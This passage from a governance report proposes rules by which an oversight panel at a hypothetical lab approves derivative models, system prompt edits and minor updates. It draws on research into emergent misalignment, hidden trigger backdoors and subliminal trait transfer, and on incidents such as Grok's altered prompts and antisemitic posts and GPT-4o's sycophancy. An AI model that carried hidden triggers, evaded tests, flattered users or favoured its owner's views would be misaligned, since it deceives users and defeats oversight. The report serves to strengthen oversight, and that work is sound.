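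Ostrel has to compare each version with the last model the panel approved. With a two-point margin, if it compared each version only with the one before it, ten successive fine-tunes that each gained 1.5 points would add 15 points without needing consent.

Even with the right comparison, the test measures a model's abilities, and many worrying changes affect only how it uses them. A helpful-only model has roughly the same knowledge as its parent and may score the same on every benchmark. A secret loyalty needn't add any skill either. Labs must also pay to test every derivative, including those that turn out to need no approval, so they will want to use short, cheap benchmarks that miss gains in other fields.

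### Behaviour changed

A small amount of training on one narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

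In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. What the model learned therefore depended on the request as well as the code, so an inspector who looked only at the code would have seen no difference between the harmless dataset and the harmful one.

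The effect varies with the model and the amount of training data. In the same study it was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, several times weaker in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder, and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. Training on 500 examples produced less of it than training on 6,000. Later work found stronger cases. In the journal version, published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used other kinds of narrowly harmful data and reached about 40%. They also found the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data.

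These figures may overstate the danger. The researchers chose bad data, and the secure-code control suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mostly doesn't have this effect. The answers were text replies to questions, usually graded by another AI model, and a model that says alarming things in a chat may not act on them. The effect may also be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored a model's alignment. A lab that tests its derivatives honestly would probably notice a model that talks about enslaving humanity. All this supports a light procedure for routine fine-tunes on familiar data, but it doesn't support exempting a fine-tune because it is small.

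Testing for behaviour is also harder than it sounds. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies between evaluation questions, so a short list of questions could easily miss it. They could also predict fine-grained alignment scores after the fine-tuning from the activations (internal signals) that the evaluation questions produced in the model beforehand. If that holds for frontier models, a panel could work out before training where a derivative is most likely to go wrong and test it there.

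The Llama experiment shows that a model can score well on honesty and still give misaligned answers. The researchers tried to repair the misaligned model by steering it towards honesty, which means adjusting its internal activations as it runs. On an honesty benchmark, the original model had scored 56.3% and the misaligned one 46.2%. The two steering methods raised the misaligned model's score to 79.4% and 74.6%, but it still gave misaligned answers 24.2% and 20.8% of the time, respectively. A panel that tested only honesty would have concluded that the derivative was better than the model it had approved.

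A hidden trigger makes testing harder. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so anyone who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model. Audits for hidden objectives may find some such triggers, but a keyholder who relies entirely on testing the finished derivative gives the lab's leaders a chance to get one approved.

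### Traits that pass through clean data

Screening the training data may not be enough to control a lab's derivative models when a model wrote that data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything that was not a number and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model without the instruction caused no such shift.

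Misalignment passed on in the same way. The researchers had a misaligned model write number sequences and also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model they trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. Before this training, the model gave none, and models trained on numbers from well-behaved teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

A short calculation makes this experimental result less surprising. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where J is the sensitivity of the outputs to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|², which cannot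 be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and generally moves towards it, whatever the inputs were about. The calculation covers only a single small step with a simple measure of error, so it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be.

It also explains the main limit on the finding, which is that teacher and student have to start from the same or very similar weights. Transfer generally failed between different models, though it worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. It was also less reliable in a small open model from the Qwen family, where it appeared for only some animals. This limit protects companies that train on a competitor's outputs, but it does little to protect a lab that trains on its own models' outputs, because models derived from the same parent share a starting point. If Ostrel used one descendant of Ostrel-4 to write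 training data for another, it would match the conditions under which Cloud and colleagues found the strongest transfer.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies rely on an earlier assessment to cover derivatives. An early template that METR wrote for companies' safety policies has a section on "safely derived models". METR's (2025) template, updated in August 2025 after the final Code appeared, uses the heading "Similarly safe or safer models". The new heading fits the final Code, under which a model need not be derived from the one whose assessment the company relies on. A talk published by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains three sibling models at once, shows that one is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the others.

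The conditions are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted. A company first needs a "safe reference model". Either this model was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or the company has completed the full risk assessment for it, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these duties. The company must also have no other reason to think the model's risks unacceptable, and must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know its own models this well.

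The company can then treat a new model as similarly safe or safer, one risk at a time, if it meets three conditions:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
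- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has increased.

The company judges all this itself. It has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainty and justify its conclusion in its report to the AI Office. The AI Office can question the reasoning, but nobody has to agree with it before release. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

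Most of the requirements the company may skip involve outsiders. For a similarly safe model, it doesn't have to commission independent evaluations before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office a new report every six months.

An emergently misaligned derivative could get past these conditions by accident. The benchmark condition concerns higher scores, and the fine-tuning in these experiments did not need to make the models more capable to misalign them. The last condition covers differences the company knows about, and a company that asked its new model only about finance would know of none. The Code requires the company to look for new risks first, so a careful company would probably test more widely, but a leader who wanted to avoid scrutiny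 would have no reason to.

The Code is also unclear about whether comparisons can be chained. If Ostrel showed that one model was similar to Ostrel-4, and that a later model was similar to that one, the small differences allowed at each step could add up. On a strict reading, a model that skipped parts of the full assessment cannot serve as a reference model, but the Code does not expressly say so. A keyholder's rule should allow comparison only with a model that the keyholder approved directly, and should let the keyholder decide whether the two are similar.

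### A rule based on inheritance

Rules based on computation or capability miss important changes. Testing a derivative's behaviour is necessary but can fail, particularly if someone has hidden something. The lab knows what it did to make each derivative, so a better rule starts from those facts and uses tests as a second check.

Ostrel's draft clause already needs a rule of this kind. Paragraph 6 covers any model at least as capable as the strongest one the panel has approved, which read literally takes in almost every full-size derivative of Ostrel-4. Five more paragraphs would sort them:

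8. A derivative is any model that Ostrel makes from a covered model's weights, or trains on outputs that it generated with a covered model.
9. A derivative inherits every restriction on its parent, including users, tasks, access and expiry date. If it has several parents, the strictest restriction of each kind applies.
10. Before anyone uses a derivative outside contained research, Ostrel must enter it in the model register with its parents, training objective, data sources and permitted users.
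11. A derivative needs consent under paragraph 1 if its training objective, any of its data sources or its permitted users differ from those the panel approved for its nearest approved ancestor. It also needs consent if the panel's tests find it more capable than that ancestor, less likely to refuse, or worse behaved. Otherwise the register entry is enough.
12. The panel may approve a training recipe in advance. A derivative that follows the recipe and passes its tests needs only a register entry.

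Inheritance matters because it sets the default for derivatives that nobody mentions to the panel. Ostrel's original rule left such a derivative unrestricted, but under paragraph 9 it keeps its parent's restrictions, so a leader who wants to use it more widely has to go to the panel or break the rule. The register also shows which derivatives need checking if the panel withdraws its consent to a parent because of a newly discovered flaw.

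The training objective is whatever the training rewards, but Ostrel's leaders could describe nearly any run as "improving helpfulness". The register should therefore contain the actual scoring instructions, and a change to those instructions should count as a change of objective. If new instructions gave higher marks to answers that praised the chief executive, an expert reading them would see it at once, even if the run was still described as "improving helpfulness".

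The data source is the person, organisation or model that produced the examples, including both the requests and the responses. Requests matter because Betley and colleagues got different results from the same code when the requests differed. If a model produced the examples, the panel needs to know which specific model, because Cloud and colleagues found that the data may contain no visible sign of a problem. New examples from an approved source would not need new consent. Otherwise, Ostrel would need consent every time it updated its customer-support records.

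A change of users matters even if the model behaves the same. The panel may have accepted weak refusals on chemistry because only 12 vetted scientists would use the model, and that reasoning fails if Ostrel gives the same weights to a chemicals trading company.

Compression has no training objective or data source of its own, so a compressed copy would pass under paragraph 11 if the tests found no difference. That is reasonable, because labs compress models constantly, but the tests have to run on the compressed copy that customers will use.

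### The burden, and recipes approved in advance

Under this rule, if half of a lab's 360 derivatives a year had a new objective, data source or group of users, the panel would get 180 requests, or three or four a week. Its three members could not study that many properly.

Inheritance can also hinder safety work. Suppose Ostrel has a helpful-only model write thousands of dangerous questions and uses them to train a filter that blocks such questions. The filter is a derivative under paragraph 8, so it inherits restrictions meant for the helpful-only model, and Ostrel couldn't put it in the public product without consent. More generally, labs train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so a new flagship model may have dozens of parent models. The panel can reduce this problem by clearing a dataset once for a stated purpose, so later models can use it without inheriting the restrictions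 of the model that wrote it.

Pre-approved recipes reduce the work further. A recipe describes a kind of training run that the panel has studied and accepted, with limits and tests. Ostrel's recipe for customer-support models might look like this.

| Part of the recipe | What the panel approved | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Ostrel-4 only | Using the recipe on a much stronger model |
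| Objective | The scoring instructions on file, word for word | A new goal under the old description |
| Data source | Support conversations from the client, with no text written by other Ostrel models | Traits passing from an unapproved model |
| Size | At most 20,000 examples and 10²¹ operations | A large training run under a small run's name |
| Users | The client's support staff and customers | Resale, or use by Ostrel's leaders |
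| Tests | Refusals, capability, and a wide set of unrelated questions that the panel changes each month | Broad side effects, and training to pass a known test |
| Repeats | One run per model | Many small changes adding up |
| Expiry | Six months | Approval outliving the evidence for it |

If ten recipes covered 150 of the 180 requests, the panel would decide on ten recipes and 30 individual cases, which is less than one decision a week. In the experiments, less data generally did less damage, so the size limit reduces the damage an honest mistake can do. However, someone could still plant a trigger with a run well within the limit.

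Recipes could become the new way around the panel. Leaders would ask for broad ones, and a recipe for "enterprise customisation" from "customer-provided data" would cover almost anything. They might also claim to follow a narrow recipe while adding a few hundred examples of their own. Inspectors can check small fine-tunes by repeating them, which takes little computation. A run of 10²¹ operations takes one hundred-thousandth as much computation as a parent that took 10²⁶. The panel could pick a few derivatives at random each quarter, have someone it trusts repeat the training from the recorded data, and compare the behaviour of the two models. Training never gives exactly the same weights twice, so small differences would prove nothing, but a large difference would show that the recorded data was incomplete or that someone had done something else to the model.

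### Ostrel's fine-tune for the government

A computation test would not have stopped Ostrel's February fine-tune for its government customer. If Ostrel-4 took 10²⁶ operations to train, the fine-tune took 1% of that, or 10²⁴. The Commission's threshold is about 33 times higher, and it doesn't apply to the original provider anyway. A capability test probably wouldn't have stopped the fine-tune either, since it made the model more willing to answer without necessarily making it much more capable. Under the EU Code, the weaker refusals would be a known difference in safeguards, and Ostrel itself would have to decide whether they materially increased the risk. With a contract waiting, it might well decide that they didn't.

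Under paragraph 11, the fine-tune needs consent for several reasons. The training rewarded answers that Ostrel-4 would have refused to give, so the objective changed. The examples came from the customer's files and staff, sources the panel had never considered. The panel had approved Ostrel-4 for the public under Ostrel's ordinary terms of use, but it had not permitted any government office to use a version with fewer refusals.

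The panel would want to know which refusals the model had lost and why. If the customer's analysts needed to discuss how a particular toxin spreads, the panel might consent to a version that answers such questions for 25 named analysts, and ask Ostrel to restore refusals on everything else. The panel would also test the model on subjects unrelated to the contract. If the customer wanted an update each month, Ostrel could ask the panel to approve a recipe with the same scoring instructions, document sources and analysts.

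It would make no difference if Ostrel's leaders replied that the customer had done the fine-tuning itself through Ostrel's service, because Ostrel controls the weights and paragraph 7 already counts partners who use the model with Ostrel's permission.

The case would be harder if the customer had too few files and Ostrel had used Ostrel-4R, its unreleased research model, to write the rest of the examples. The fine-tune would then have two parent models. If the panel had allowed only 40 researchers to use Ostrel-4R, that limit would also apply to the government version, and the office couldn't use it without the panel's express consent. Because both parents come from Ostrel-4, a hidden trait in Ostrel-4R could also pass into the government's model through examples that looked ordinary. Screening the examples therefore wouldn't be enough, and the panel would have to examine Ostrel-4R itself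 before approving the government's version.

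## Covering system prompts and other settings outside the weights

In early March, Ostrel added a paragraph about the company and its chief executive to the public assistant's system prompt. This change involved no training, so if the panel's consent covers only the weights, Ostrel needs nobody's permission for it. The panel's consent should therefore cover the whole deployed configuration.

### What can change without retraining

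A model's safety can depend heavily on its system prompt. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that the system prompt for its chatbot Grok contained the policy on which requests to refuse. xAI found that including the policy greatly reduced harmful answers, and that adding instructions against lying and bias sharply reduced both. An employee who deleted the policy and these instructions would remove much of the protection that a keyholder had tested.

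Prompts may also matter more as models get better at following them. In tests reported in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), an automated auditor tried to get models to cooperate with misuse during multi-step tasks. Grok 4.20 cooperated 18% of the time, and 32% when the test also overrode its system prompt. The older Grok 4 cooperated 16% of the time with or without the override. xAI attributes the newer model's weakness to its improved ability to follow system prompts.

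Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. An engineer can loosen one by raising the score at which it blocks. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email, and permissions decide which files and accounts those tools can reach.

Retrieval sources are documents that the product looks up and passes to the model with the user's question. *No Grok No*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a few retrieved sources, rather than the prompt, may have caused one of Grok's partisan answers. If so, someone who controls the sources can change the model's answers without editing the prompt.

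An operator can also steer the model by adjusting its activations as it runs, as researchers did to make the misaligned Llama model more honest. In the simplest method, the software adds α*v* to the activations at one layer. Here *v* is a fixed list of numbers associated with a trait such as honesty, and α sets the strength. Setting α to zero would undo the change.

Routing software selects which model answers each request. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the name "grok-voice-latest" began to point to a new model, Grok Voice 3.0, on 14 October. Customers who used that name moved to the new model automatically.

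The table gives rough estimates of how quickly people with the right access could change each setting at a large lab.

| Setting | Time to change it | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes | One |
| Filters | Minutes to move a threshold, weeks to train a new filter | One for a threshold, a small team for a new filter |
| Tools and permissions | Minutes to switch on an existing tool, weeks to build one | One or two administrators |
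| Retrieval sources | Minutes to block or favour a source; web pages also change without the lab doing anything | One |
| Activation adjustments | Days to prepare, minutes to switch on | One or two specialists |
| Routing | Minutes | One |

A lab can require a second person to review each change, but this is an internal control that its leaders can waive.

### Three changes to Grok in 2025

In February 2025, an X user posting as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of Grok 3's instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that they included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." By 23 February, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made it without asking anyone, that xAI reversed it once users pointed it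 out, and that Musk was not involved. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief. Babuschkin defended xAI by saying it deliberately left its prompts open for users to read. But the prompt also included an instruction never to display it. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports his explanation that this was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident.

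On 14 May, Grok's account on X, the social network that xAI owns, repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated conversations. Platformer reports that this went on for several hours. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, which it said had violated its policies and circumvented its review of prompt changes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* describes the statement as far from precise about who was responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

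The July incident was longer and more serious. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that helped to assemble the text Grok's X account received. The update added a set of old instructions, and Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, once calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the account at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update, according to the company's full statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces. xAI blamed obsolete code and did not blame any individual. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company apologised, removed the code and said it would publish the new prompt. xAI also said it had added monitoring and checks before release.

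No public evidence shows that Musk or any other xAI leader ordered these changes. Musk had advertised an improved Grok a few days before the July posts, but xAI attributed the posts to the later code update. The cases still show a drafter which gaps a rule should close. In February one employee could change the prompt alone, and in May someone got around the review that was supposed to prevent this. In July the change came through the software that assembles the prompt, so a rule that covered only the prompt file could have missed it.

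### What publishing the prompts achieved

Outsiders could read Grok's system prompt because xAI published it. Over the 4 July weekend, before the code update, xAI edited the prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that another new instruction told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Journalists noticed both edits within days.

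xAI's investigation instead blamed three other lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that line in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. Anyone relying on the repository on 8 July would have studied the wrong text. Willison thought xAI's manual publishing process was clearly inadequate and that the repository should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

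His search is the clearest comparison between what xAI published and what it later said was live. Outsiders can also ask a chatbot to print its instructions, and *System Prompts Leaks* collects prompts said to come from Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, but this method is unreliable. For example, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, refused to show its prompt. Willison later thought a display fault might be the cause. He also thought the text another user had obtained might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, and he concluded that outsiders could not tell for sure. A keyholder needs access to the running system and an approved manifest to compare it with. The manifest is a signed record of the exact files and settings the keyholder approved.

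Even a complete and accurate prompt wouldn't explain everything a model does. Later in July, users found that Grok 4 searched X for Musk's opinions before it answered questions about subjects such as Israel and abortion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that Grok 4's official prompt did not tell it to do this. xAI said the model knew that xAI had made it and searched for what the company or Musk had said to align its answer with theirs. xAI then added a line telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Willison (2025) linked to the published edit, so the repository worked as intended in this case.

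The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison (2025), thought it credulous to blame Grok's July posts on a system prompt alone, arguing that a small prompt change couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, Grok's weights or other safeguards were part of the cause, and the same prompt could have been harmless on another model. A keyholder should therefore approve a prompt together with the model that will use it, and review it again when the model changes.

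Another weakness of xAI's promise to publish its prompts was that the company could stop. When xAI made the promise in May 2025, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wrote in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that publication might be a good step, or might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. The practice does seem to have lapsed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, still described xAI as publishing its prompts regularly. But at the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed that the last change was six months old, even though xAI had released Grok 4.20 in the meantime. The 2025 model card for Grok 4 had a section committing xAI to publish prompts, and the 2026 card for Grok 4.20 has none.

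xAI's safety policies don't fill the gap. In its December 2025 policy, xAI (2025) named system prompts as a safeguard but did not include them among the four kinds of information it might publish. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) still counts prompts as a safeguard. It says it may test a model again after events such as an updated release or a serious incident, but it does not list prompt edits among those events. In March 2026, X investigated another wave of racist Grok posts, as OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records. Outsiders who wanted to know whether a prompt edit was to blame could check only prompt text that was months old.

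### What other labs disclose

Most labs disclose less than xAI did in 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their frontier chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. By April 2026, Anthropic was the only major lab that published the system prompts of its chat products, according to Willison (2026).

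Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and logs the changes. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic doesn't do this for the interface through which businesses build their own products on Claude, and that the published prompts leave out descriptions of the tools the model can use. Those descriptions would matter a good deal to a keyholder.

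In Europe, the Code of Practice asks companies to include the system prompt in each model report they send to the AI Office. These reports normally come months apart, and a company can rewrite a prompt many times between them. Publishing prompts and reporting them to regulators both help people find a bad edit after it takes effect, but neither lets anyone outside the lab block it.

### A rule for the deployed configuration

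Four paragraphs added to Ostrel's clause would cover the settings as well as the weights:

13. The panel's consent covers a deployed configuration for a named product. It includes the weights, all text the model receives from Ostrel's software, and the filters, tools, permissions, retrieval rules, activation adjustments and routing. Outside contained research, Ostrel may run a covered model only in a configuration the panel has approved, except as paragraphs 14 to 16 allow.
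14. Each change to a configuration belongs to one of the classes in the table below. If it fits more than one, the strictest applies. The panel must answer requests for consent within three working days, and silence is not consent.
15. Ostrel may always switch a product off, or return it to a configuration whose approval is still valid. It must tell the panel the same day.
16. If waiting would risk serious harm, Ostrel may make a change at once where the table allows it, and must tell the panel within an hour. The change lapses after 72 hours unless the panel approves it. Ostrel may not use this path again for a similar change within 30 days.

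| Class of change | Example of a prompt edit | What Ostrel must do first | Emergency path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Keep answers under 200 words" | Run the panel's automatic tests and record the edit | Not needed |
| Narrower topics or permissions | "Do not give doses for this drug" | Tell the panel the same day | Not needed |
| Wider topics | "You may explain how this toxin spreads" | Get consent | Yes |
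| Whose interests the model serves | "Do not mention lawsuits against the chief executive" | Get consent | No |
| Wider tools or permissions | "You may send emails without asking the user" | Get consent | No |

The class for interests covers anything that changes how the model treats Ostrel, its leaders, owners, customers or competitors, or any government, party or candidate. A change that also narrows the model's topics still belongs in this class, because an instruction can serve the chief executive by making the model say less. The February edit to Grok would fall in this class, even though it allowed no new subject and only told the model to ignore some sources.

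Changes to the other settings fit the same classes. Loosening a filter counts as widening topics, and removing critical newspapers from the search results counts as a change of interests. If the rule covered only prompts, a leader could get the effect of the February instruction by blocking the same sources in the search software, and users would find no sign of it in the prompt. Ostrel doesn't need consent each time the web changes, because paragraph 13 covers the rules for choosing sources, not the pages they return.

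An activation adjustment always needs consent, although Ostrel could use the emergency path for it. An expert can read a new sentence in a prompt, but can learn very little about how the model will behave from a list of several thousand numbers. Routing requests to another configuration already approved for the same product needs only a record. Any other routing needs consent, so a name such as "Ostrel-latest" can't start pointing to a model the panel has never seen.

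Business customers often write their own system prompts, and the panel can't review thousands of those. It would instead approve limits on how customers may change the model's behaviour. xAI, for example, lets customers set guidelines for how Grok handles violence, profanity and sexual content. There, the panel would test the loosest permitted setting and check that customers couldn't remove the refusals that matter most.

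### Daily edits and urgent fixes

Engineers will object, fairly, that they adjust prompts every day and that a safety fix can't wait for three experts to meet. In July, xAI needed to remove the added instructions from Grok within hours, and each day of delay would have done more damage.

The classes keep most edits away from the panel. Suppose Ostrel makes 100 prompt edits a month, of which 80 change only wording and 12 only add refusals or remove permissions. The panel would decide on the other eight, about two a week. Main prompts may also change less often than the objection assumes. By November 2025, about six months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the Future of Life Institute had counted three updates to each model's published prompt. Those counts leave out tool descriptions and other products, so the total was probably higher.

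Fixing a bad change usually needs no consent either. xAI ended the July incident by disabling the account and deleting the added instructions, and paragraph 15 would allow both immediately. Ostrel would need the emergency path when no earlier configuration solves the problem. During a disease outbreak, for example, a biological filter might block every question that named the pathogen, including doctors' questions about treatment. Ostrel could loosen the filter at once, and the panel would have 72 hours to decide whether the new setting was too loose.

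At the deadline, Ostrel's software should restore the last approved configuration automatically, so nobody has to remember to do it. If restoring it would bring the danger back, Ostrel can instead switch off the affected feature under paragraph 15. The panel also needs one member on call at weekends, or the software will undo good fixes that the panel was too slow to approve.

A 72-hour limit is too long to prevent harm by itself. The July incident lasted about 16 hours and the May one only several hours, so a leader could do a lot in three days, particularly just before an election. The emergency path therefore excludes new permissions and changes to the model's interests. This exclusion can delay fixes. xAI fixed Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's opinions by telling the model how to treat its owner's views, a change that would have needed consent first. The lab could have turned off the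 search tool while it waited, and a member on call could probably have approved such a plainly worded line within a day.

The wording class is the easiest to abuse, and a line that looks harmless can do damage. Two of the three lines xAI blamed for the July incident were about style. One told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the other told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that they led Grok to repeat hateful views from earlier posts in a thread. Under Ostrel's rule, a reviewer might have classed both as wording. Someone other than Ostrel's leaders should therefore have the final say on an edit's class, but even an honest reviewer can misjudge a line's effect from reading it alone.

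The automatic tests are meant to catch these cases. Before a wording edit takes effect, Ostrel runs the complete product on questions that the panel controls and changes regularly, and compares the answers with those of the approved configuration. If the model refuses less often, or treats political groups or companies differently, the edit needs consent. The tests must use the text the model receives after all the software has added its parts. They should also include hostile conversations, because a polite question would not have revealed the problem in July.

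### Ostrel's paragraph about its chief executive

Under paragraph 14, Ostrel's March edit needs consent because it concerns Ostrel and its leader. Suppose the new paragraph tells the assistant to rely on Ostrel's published statements about the chief executive and to avoid speculation about his motives. Ostrel's leaders say the old answers were inconsistent, which may be true. The panel should ask to see examples, since the assistant may have been giving wrong dates or repeating a false story.

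The panel could then test the edit with pairs of questions, such as "Has Ostrel's chief executive misled investors?" and the same question about the head of a rival lab. xAI uses a similar method to measure political bias in Grok, asking a question in both directions and having another model score the difference between the two answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). If Ostrel's average score rose from 0.1 to 0.4 after the edit, the edit would be protecting the chief executive, whatever its intent. The panel might reject it and instead accept a line telling the assistant to describe Ostrel and its executives by the same standards as any other company.

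Ostrel's leaders might then try to get the same result another way. They couldn't use the emergency path, because the edit concerns their own interests. Removing critical articles from the assistant's search results would fall in the same class as the paragraph. They might also submit a wording edit that asked the assistant to be "constructive about business leaders", without naming anyone. The panel's paired questions would have a fair chance of catching that edit, provided some were about the chief executive and Ostrel did not know which questions the panel would use.

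## Deciding which changes count as minor

Ostrel's leaders shipped Ostrel-4.1 in late March without asking the panel because they considered it a minor update. Any rule that exempts minor changes needs someone to decide which changes are minor. If that person answers to the lab's leaders, the leaders can avoid approval by having a change labeled minor.

### OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models and features before release. Former OpenAI staff and directors have since described several occasions when a product skipped this review or nearly did. Some testified under oath, while other accounts come only from press reports.

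*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises press reporting on the GPT-4 features by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who relied on insiders. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Toner also accused Altman publicly, though not in court, of giving the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to the subject. It also pointed to an independent review, which had found that the directors did not fire Altman in 2023 over concerns about product safety. Because that finding concerns the directors' motives, it doesn't settle whether Altman's information was accurate.

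Hagey reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors. According to AIChief, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board evaluated it. She said the model posed no significant risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Hagey described the event as a test and Campbell described it as a deployment, which shows how easily a company could choose the label that suits it.

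Mira Murati's testimony is the strongest evidence because she described, under oath, a conversation she took part in. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reports. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she then checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety board. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

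Altman gave no detailed rebuttal when Musk's lawyer confronted him with former directors' accusations of dishonesty. He mostly asked the lawyer to point him to specific testimony or said he was not aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), so no court has decided whether Altman misled Murati. He may have misunderstood the lawyers. Murati now runs a rival AI company, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

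In Murati's account, the review nearly failed before any vote, because the chief executive's report of legal advice could have settled whether the safety board needed to look at the model. She caught the problem because she was senior enough to ask the head of the legal department directly. A junior engineer would probably have accepted the chief executive's word. An approval rule should therefore require that any decision to exempt a change from review be written down where everyone at the lab can read it.

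### A "fairly subtle" update to GPT-4o

A lab can also misjudge a change without trying to avoid review. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of how this happened.

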